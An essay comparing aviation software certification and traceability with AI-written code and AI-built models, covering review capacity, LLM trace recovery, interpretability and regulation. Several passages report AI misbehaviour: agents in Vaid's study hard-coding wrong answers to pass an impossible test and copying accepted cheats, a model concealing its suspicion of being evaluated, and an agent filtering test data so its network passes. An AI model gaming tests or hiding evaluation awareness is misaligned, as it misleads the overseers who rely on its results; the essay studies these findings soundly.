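Language models make code easier to write and change, but they don't add to the functions an aircraft must perform. The landing-gear warning has the same high-level requirements, H1 and H2, whether a model implements them in five lines or fifty. Program size and frequent change also cause different problems. Reading a new million-line program takes as long as reading 100 versions of a 10,000-line program, but the 100 versions also require 100 change impact analyses.

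### Reading a million lines

People have to read code slowly to find mistakes in it. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, though the developers still missed a large share of the defects. According to an anonymous note on the snippet-sharing site Cacher, reviewers should read no more than 300 lines an hour, and they find far fewer defects after 90 minutes.

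Suppose reviewers of safety-critical code manage 150 lines an hour. One reading of a million lines then takes about 6,700 hours. If agents produce that much every week, and each reader works 40 hours, the team needs about 170 people who do nothing but read:

| New or changed lines per week | Lines read per hour | Full-time readers, one per line | Full-time readers, two per line |
|---|---|---|---|
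| 1,000,000 | 150 | 167 | 333 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 83 | 167 |
| 100,000 | 150 | 17 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that nobody has to reread a line after a correction and that people can concentrate for eight hours a day. If people can read carefully for only three hours a day, the number of readers needed rises from 167 to 444. The table also leaves out the tests. If the test code is twice as long as the program and someone reads that too, the number rises from 167 to 500.

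A single reading is far less thorough than the strictest checks. At $100 an hour, a reading costs about 67 cents a line. Darlington's table-based check took about nine hours a line, which would cost $900 at the same rate. Checking a million lines a week that way would take 225,000 people working full time.

A team that builds protection systems has little reason to produce a million lines a week. One person could read Darlington's original 20,000 lines once in a little over three weeks. Agents may write many drafts, but reviewers need to read only the version the team wants to deliver. Review can therefore keep pace with AI if the critical program stays small and the team limits how often it releases a new version, but not if the team delivers whatever the agents produce.

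### How AI companies review their own code

Companies that build AI have already run into this limit, although none of their figures concern certified software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. Some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI say AI writes all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

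Such percentages depend on what people count. Anthropic's chief executive said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of its teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated a company-wide average closer to 50%. AI's share is clearly rising, though. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main code.

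The best evidence that review is falling behind comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which covers 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, programmers wrote more code, but reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision, so output rose less than coding did. A company that sells AI code review sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

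Anthropic has responded to the growing volume of code by having people review less of it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes per day in the company's main codebase grew from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 625 people an eight-hour day. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, calls line-by-line human review at its pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible". Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code and reviews every change to it. A classifier then decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

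From June to September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Even so, the number of bad changes may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes than before.

The process also depends on being able to undo mistakes. Anthropic's employees try new features first, and the wider release is gradual. Engineers can also quickly switch off a faulty feature, which they could not do for a landing-gear warning in an aircraft at 400 feet.

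### Should anyone still read the code?

Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on writing readable code, announced in July 2026 that he no longer read the code his agents produced. He relied instead on tests, coverage measures and other automatic constraints, according to *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026). Martin later backed away from part of this approach.

People who read code miss defects, so a process without human readers would be an improvement if it let fewer defects through than the present one. Seemann sees no inherent reason why it couldn't, despite first asking how anyone would know that the code was correct.

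Some teams already use AI-written code that people have not reviewed. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which agents wrote every line, including the tests, in about a tenth of the time people would have needed. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, puts the product at more than a million lines after five months. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), people did not review the code, and the team went from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week as its models improved.

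The argument has some force in certification. In the landing-gear program, tests and coverage analysis expose the mute switch and the missing code for L3 without anyone reading the code, and someone who did read it could still miss the danger in L4.

Reading does catch other faults. Suppose a model writes:

```
warning = airborne && height_ft <= 400 && !gear_down;
```

The seven tests achieve MC/DC, and they all pass because they use only heights of 0, 400, 500 and 800 feet. But the horn wrongly stays silent between 400 and 500 feet. A test at 499 feet would expose the mistake. A reviewer who compares the line with L2 sees 400 where there should be 500. A machine-checked proof could replace this review, but only if the specification is correct.

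Seemann's comparison is also hard to make for the most critical software. A company can count the changes it has to undo each month and see whether it does better without human review. But catastrophic failures of aircraft software should be so rare that nobody could tell from experience whether dropping human review had made them ten times more likely.

Seemann points out that a court can punish the person who approved a release but cannot imprison a language model. Liability gives that person a reason to take care, but it doesn't give them time to read the code. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) is enthusiastic about coding agents but argues that the hard part of engineering is now deciding whether to trust the code. An engineer who approves a million lines without reading them is trusting the process that checked them, so a regulator would need evidence about that process.

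### Can language models find the traces?

A coding agent can record which requirement each piece of code implements as it writes, but much AI-written code has no such links. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents' descriptions of their own changes are not always accurate. Researchers are therefore trying to use language models to work out the links after the code is written.

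*R2Code* (2026) formally defines the task as picking the true links from all possible pairs of a requirement and a piece of code. A tourism program with 58 requirements and 116 code files has 6,728 possible pairs, of which only 308 are true links. Doubling both the requirements and the files would quadruple the number of possible pairs.

A common method for finding the files that implement a requirement has two steps. Software first converts the requirement and each file into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the 20 files whose numbers are closest to the requirement's. A language model then checks whether each of those files helps implement the requirement, but the model can't recover a relevant file that the first step left out. In the tourism program, six files handle a visitor's feedback about a site, and the method found only the two whose wording resembled the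 requirement.

Newer models can process a whole program at once. Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time, along with all the code, and told it to prefer a wrong link to a missed one. In another version, they had one copy of the model argue for links, a second argue against them and a third decide. They tested these methods on the tourism program, a healthcare program and Dronology, which controls drones.

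Recall is the share of true links that a method finds, and precision is the share of its proposed links that are true. Applied to a project with 10,000 true links, the average results would look roughly like this:

| Method | Recall | Precision | True links missed | Links to check | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 42.3% | 43.6% | 5,800 | 9,700 | 5,500 |
| Whole program | 80.9% | 17.8% | 1,900 | 45,000 | 37,000 |
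| Debate | 71.0% | 24.5% | 2,900 | 29,000 | 22,000 |

Checking 45,000 proposed links at two minutes each would take 1,500 hours, and 1,900 links would still be missing. Even a method that found 99% of the links would miss 100. On Dronology, the dataset whose subject is closest to aircraft software, the whole-program method found only 70% of the links.

Other experiments gave broadly similar results. In *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025), GPT-4o traced requirements to individual lines in five small games with 79% recall and 67% precision. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of about 60–70% and concludes that people still have to supervise the tracing. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o and GPT-5, but nobody has shown that they come close to finding every link in a certified program.

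These researchers mostly treat a missed link as worse than a wrong one, because an analyst can discard wrong links but may never discover the missing ones. For certification, a wrong link can be just as harmful. If a model misses the link between L2 and line 2, the code appears in the table without a requirement and someone investigates, but if it wrongly links the mute switch to L2, nobody has a reason to investigate. Instructing a model to prefer wrong links to missed ones would make such undetected errors more likely unless a careful reviewer checked every link.

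A safer use is to run the model as a second check. Engineers or agents would record traces during development, and another model would look for links that conflict with them. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that recovery methods all work after the fact, and proposes building the traces into the code. Links would then be harder to lose when the code changes, but someone would still have to judge whether they were right.

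### Do AI reviewers count as independent?

If people cannot read everything, companies will want AI to review the code as well. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations already let agents review code that the same agents had written. In aviation, a team could take certification credit for such a review only if it had qualified the tool or a person had checked the result.

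A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, just as diverse protection systems in a nuclear plant help only to the extent that they fail in different ways. One model may make many of the same mistakes in separate conversations.

All the AI reviewers in Anthropic's process are copies of Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) gives some rough evidence from five weeks of personal logs, which include 51 occasions when a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude. On 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as one that counted a customer's refund twice. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong.

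The logs do not show how many of those bugs Claude would have found on a second attempt, which is the comparison that matters. Twelve of the 29 cases also came from one large change, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Paddo provides stronger evidence from a test in which models repeated the same programming tasks. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini passed them every time. But using a different supplier does not guarantee different mistakes, since every model failed another of the tasks.

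AI reviewers can still catch many faults. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website, it found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of them. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the automated review would have helped, but other checks would have to find the remaining two thirds.

Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade the agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve. An agent could cheat by, for example, adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

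Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier work, in which code that passed the tests was marked "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer, another copy of the same model. It approved only one of 172 cheats, which shows that a model can reliably spot blatant rule-breaking by copies of itself. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and other agents still learned from it. Of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated anyway.

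Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early. A warning in the team's chat kept cheating down to 20% when the file did not mark the cheat as accepted. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The effect depended heavily on the model. It appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two smaller open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task contained an impossible test, which is unusual, although real projects do have faulty tests.

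Vaid studied agents that write code and did not test whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing bad work accepted. Still, the results are a reason to keep AI reviewers from seeing the code authors' conversations and earlier verdicts. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. This resembles aviation's existing rule that, for software at the higher levels, someone other than the programmer writes the tests from the requirements.

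A company would therefore have to measure whether its AI reviewers are independent, since listing different models in a process diagram would not establish it. The company could plant known faults in a program, have each reviewer look for them separately, and count how many faults all of them miss.

### A complete table that nobody understands

If AI fills in the trace table and other AI systems check it, a regulator might receive a complete set of evidence for a program that no engineer understands.

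Besides finding faults, review teaches people how the system works, because they read each other's changes. Wang lists both purposes. Automation does not replace the second. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. Probably no one person has ever understood all the software on an airliner either, but when people wrote the code, each part had an author who had at least thought about it. AI-written code may have parts that no person has ever thought about.

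This matters most when the safety assessors have a question the table does not answer. For example, when the landing-gear team wanted to let the software lower the gear by itself, the traces for L4 were all correct, but someone still had to notice that the new line depended on L4.

A person can understand such a dependency without reading every line if the design is simple enough and well explained. A company could check whether the engineers who will sign for the software understand it by asking them what happens if the altimeter fails at 400 feet just after take-off, and comparing their answers with a simulation. Engineers who had only confirmed that every row of the traceability matrix was filled in would probably get it wrong.

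## What could be traced when AI designs an AI system?

If one AI trains another, nobody can read the resulting weights the way an engineer can read the landing-gear program to find out what happens when the altimeter fails. People may not have made the choices that produced those weights, either.

AI already does some of the work of designing AI systems. Anthropic had Claude train other models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating people's privacy (*Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026). Claude searched the literature and proposed the methods and data itself. In all ten cases, it improved the models' scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. The benchmarks were public, and Claude did not choose them.

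### One requirement and thousands of decisions

Suppose the landing-gear team gives an AI agent a single requirement: report from the camera image whether the gear is down, with no more than one error in 10,000 landings. The agent chooses a network, collects photographs and generates more, writes the training program, trains 300 versions, writes the tests and delivers the version that scores best.

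The agent discards every photograph that two labelling models disagree about. This removes the photographs of oil-stained doors, although the rule looks sensible. The agent filters the test photographs in the same way, so the network passes its test.

In aviation, this filter would probably count as a derived requirement and go to the safety assessors, as L4 did. An AI agent might make thousands of such decisions, too many for the assessors to judge. The company would need a rule for which ones to send them. The rule could cover any decision that excludes data, changes how training scores the model, or changes a test.

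A full chain from the requirement to the delivered network would contain these items:

| Item | Can the company record it? | Can someone reproduce it? | Can a person review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | yes | not applicable | yes |
| Data sources and filters | yes | yes, if the company saves any data that a model generated | the filters, yes; the data, only in samples |
| Training code | yes | yes | yes, if there is not too much of it |
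| Reward definitions (how training scores the model) | yes | yes for fixed rules; less reliably if a model gives the scores | the rule, yes; what a model will learn from it, no |
| Configuration | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate versions | yes, if the company keeps them | rarely exactly | the scores and the reasons for each change, but not the weights |
| Evaluations | yes | roughly | yes, including the expected answers |
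| Released model | yes, exactly | only by repeating the training | its behaviour in tests, but not the weights |

Recording mostly requires storage and discipline. Reproducing a large model is harder, because a full training run is expensive and small differences in how parallel processors round numbers can lead to different weights.

Review is the weakest part of the trace. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the company checks its tasks before training, looking for ones a model could pass by cheating and for instructions that do not match the reward. The check found numerous problems but missed some, and Anthropic trained on the affected tasks. The company had not measured how effective the check was. It also searched for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and people who reviewed the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

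Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily to write code and generate data, so errors in one model could affect the next. The risks the company assesses include the poisoning of future models' training data. It judged the overall risk very low, but wrote that the errors it found in its own processes reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

### Behaviour specifications as requirements

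The first item in the chain has to come from people. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These documents are the closest thing general-purpose models have to high-level requirements.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Some of the spec's clauses lead directly to tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example in which a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. The developer's instruction has more authority, so the model passes only if it writes one haiku. This resembles a requirements-based test, with the clause as the requirement.

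The public record doesn't document any steps between the clause and the test result. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out training recipes, which may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The company could privately link each clause to the data and rewards meant to teach it, but not to the model's weights, because nobody can identify which weights implement the haiku rule.

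OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a new clause, which leaves a requirement with no implementation, like L3. Training may also accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, much as the mute switch conflicted with H1. The other two reasons have no close counterpart in ordinary code. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

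Guo and Wolfe tested how often OpenAI's models comply with 225 clauses, using 596 prompts they wrote with help from language models. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking therefore failed on about 66 prompts, and an aviation team would have to explain each failure.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model, and there are fewer than three per clause. By the formula for reactor protection systems, three passes out of three would show with 99% confidence only that a model breaks a clause less than about 79% of the time, and only if the prompts were a random sample of real use. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and was also the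 highest-scoring model, though people had checked the grading instructions against answers they had labelled themselves.

Earlier results from outside the companies were similar. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Spec. These models are now outdated, and newer ones may do better.

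The specifications would not pass an aviation review, which checks that requirements can be tested and do not contradict each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports direct contradictions and ambiguous principles in the specifications of the time. The study made models choose between two legitimate principles, and where their answers diverged widely, the text tended to have a fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objects that Claude itself decides how to balance competing principles, so Anthropic has not fully specified what Claude should do. OpenAI answers that no written constitution can anticipate every case. This is true, but it means that people cannot review all of the intended behaviour in advance.

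Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that even perfect compliance with a specification would not show that a model has no objectionable behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, because a developer is unlikely to publish such behaviour. Chan also warns that pressure to report good results could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or drop the clauses that are hardest for their models to follow.

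### From an answer back to the training data

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify the training examples responsible for a model's output. If the camera network mistakes an oil stain for a wheel, engineers would want to know which photographs caused the error. They could remove one photograph, retrain the network and see whether the output changes, but testing each of 48,000 photographs this way would require 48,000 retrainings.

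Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence = *g*(output) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(example)

Here *g* is a list with one number per weight, showing how to change that weight to make the output, or the training example, more likely. *H* describes how sharply the model's total error curves as the weights change. The simplest version leaves out *H*, multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. For example, if a network has two weights and the output's list is (1, 2), a photograph with the list (2, 1) has an influence of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so training on it made the output more likely. A photograph with the list (2, −1) has an influence of 2 − 2 = 0.

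In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates find the right examples. They trained small language models, removed from the training data all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and trained the models again. For the cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences rated "most influential" had been removed.

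The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best result was 35% or 26%, depending on the training text. Many of the other sentences were related to the fact but might, for example, mention only Paris when the fact was about Paris and France.

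Some behaviour may have no identifiable source. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it got about 660 of the facts they tested right. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and retrained the model. The retrained model got 261 of those facts wrong. It still got the other 400 or so right, either by guessing from related text or from sentences the filter had missed.

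Tracing a fact to its sources is harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each one came from. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. Adding decoys that copied the question's wording but not its content reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. The team found that averaging over a whole document obscured the few words that mattered. Counting only the highest-scoring words and changing how the method measures error helped a great deal, and in one test raised the share of sources found from 1% to 100%.

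Training data attribution methods are improving, but a good score does not guarantee that changing the data they list will change the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples. The methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a preferred claim, so a regulator would have to specify the method beforehand.

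Attribution to single examples also misses faults that come from the whole collection. Anthropic notes that each example of a model declining a request may be reasonable, but with too many of them the model may learn to refuse harmless requests. A reviewer who traced the fault to any one example would find nothing wrong with that example.

### From an answer back to the model's features

Interpretability researchers instead look for explanations inside the model. One method, circuit tracing, builds a replacement model out of "features", patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the method then produces a graph for one prompt, from the input through the features to the output. The strength of each link is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight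 of its connection.

The seven-weight network is simple enough to trace without a replacement. For the photograph of the stained door, its first neuron has the value 0.6 and a connection of 1, so it contributes 0.6 to the answer "down". The second has the value 0 and contributes nothing. The whole answer comes from the first neuron, which only measures how much darker the patch is than the background. An engineer who saw this would realise that the network does not detect wheels, which neither the code nor the test scores would have revealed.

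Researchers have done something similar for narrow behaviours of large models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers. The model answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. They traced much of the drop to a single feature connected with refusal. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like work a colleague presents at a lab meeting, and it explains most of only one behaviour in an old model.

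A newer method describes a model's internal activity in words. One model writes the description and another tries to reconstruct the activity from it, which rewards informative descriptions. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and traced unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data. In a separate trial, Anthropic found that auditing agents with these descriptions were better at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, even without seeing its training data.

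The same audit found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with a background level of 4%. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion. This makes the evaluations in the chain weaker evidence.

Root causes are not always easy to find. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it could not identify a single cause. Its pre-release audits had not shown that the models were misaligned to this degree.

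A trace through a replacement model can also misrepresent the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the technique to an image generator, notes that a graph may be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model's behavior. It therefore tests the graph by switching off features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Level A software needs a similar check for any code the compiler adds.

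Some leading groups have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering models towards more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand models towards monitoring them and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reviewers have less of its reasoning to read.

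Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier researchers blamed the wrong cause for the confusing ones. In improved image models, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it holds, reviewers might one day be able to check what each part of a network is for, as they do with lines of code. At present, a circuit trace explains one answer to one prompt, so it cannot show that the rest of the model contains nothing like the mute switch.

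### What developers must record by law

The main laws on AI require documents about a model or system, but not links from each requirement to the part that implements it:

| Rules | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| DO-178C, levels A to C | links from each requirement to code and tests, and back |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | technical documentation of the design, data and testing; automatic logs of events in use |
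| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | technical documentation of training and testing |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | safety procedures, tests and reports of critical incidents |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must show that a high-risk system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance before they sell it. If such rules applied to the landing-gear camera, its log might record that the network reported "down" at 14:02. Investigators could use that entry to establish what happened, but not why the network was wrong. The technical documentation should describe how the agent filtered its photographs, though nobody would have to link the filter to the requirement it put at risk.

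The code of practice that accompanies the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Chan reports that it requires developers to submit their behaviour specifications to the EU's AI Office. Developers may also have to document how well a model follows its specification, but probably only where a clause concerns a systemic risk such as harmful manipulation. The code does not list failure to follow the law as a systemic risk.

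ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, counted three US states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, which describe how developers manage severe risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws the company supported. Through these laws, the public learns more about a developer's procedures than about how any particular behaviour got into a model.

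### Should frontier AI meet the standards of aircraft or reactors?

Amodei now wants binding regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA because, he argues, frontier models, like aircraft, are valuable but could kill many people if built badly. Independent assessors would test each model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material and might then need stricter rules.

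Amodei's proposal includes a power to refuse approval like the FAA's, but it doesn't require the evidence the FAA does. Assessors would test the finished model, whereas an aircraft maker could not get a program approved at level A with such tests alone. If regulators applied DO-178C literally to a model whose failure could be catastrophic, no developer could comply, and the standard would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but they would need to defend it as one rather than as ordinary certification.

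ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards for developers' published safety frameworks. It reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration was already regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. If so, developers would at least know from written standards what they had to show.

In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Ion Stoica (2026), a computer scientist who co-founded several AI companies, argues against relying on approval before release, because a tester would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. Stoica would keep testing as a baseline but put most of the effort into monitoring systems in use and holding people liable for harm.

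That is a serious objection to copying aviation, where the safety assessment starts from a known function and known conditions. Unlike the landing-gear warning, which has one function, a general-purpose model has no defined set of functions. Monitoring has the opposite weakness, because it may detect harm only after it has happened. It suits frequent, recoverable failures better than a biological attack, which is one reason Amodei wants tests first.

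Others doubt that anyone could run such a system yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal from OpenAI and found that it specified the legal structure, especially how it would override state laws, far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. *What Should Be Done*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that people can learn what good AI safety practice looks like only in the real world. Aviation's rules also grew out of experience, but its regulators could learn from failures limited to one aircraft at a time.

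The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large AI developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating each model or use. An inspector could then examine how a company chooses data, defines rewards and checks the work of its AI agents across all its models, without having to interpret any model's weights. For example, an inspector who read the landing-gear agent's rule for discarding photographs could ask to see the discarded ones.
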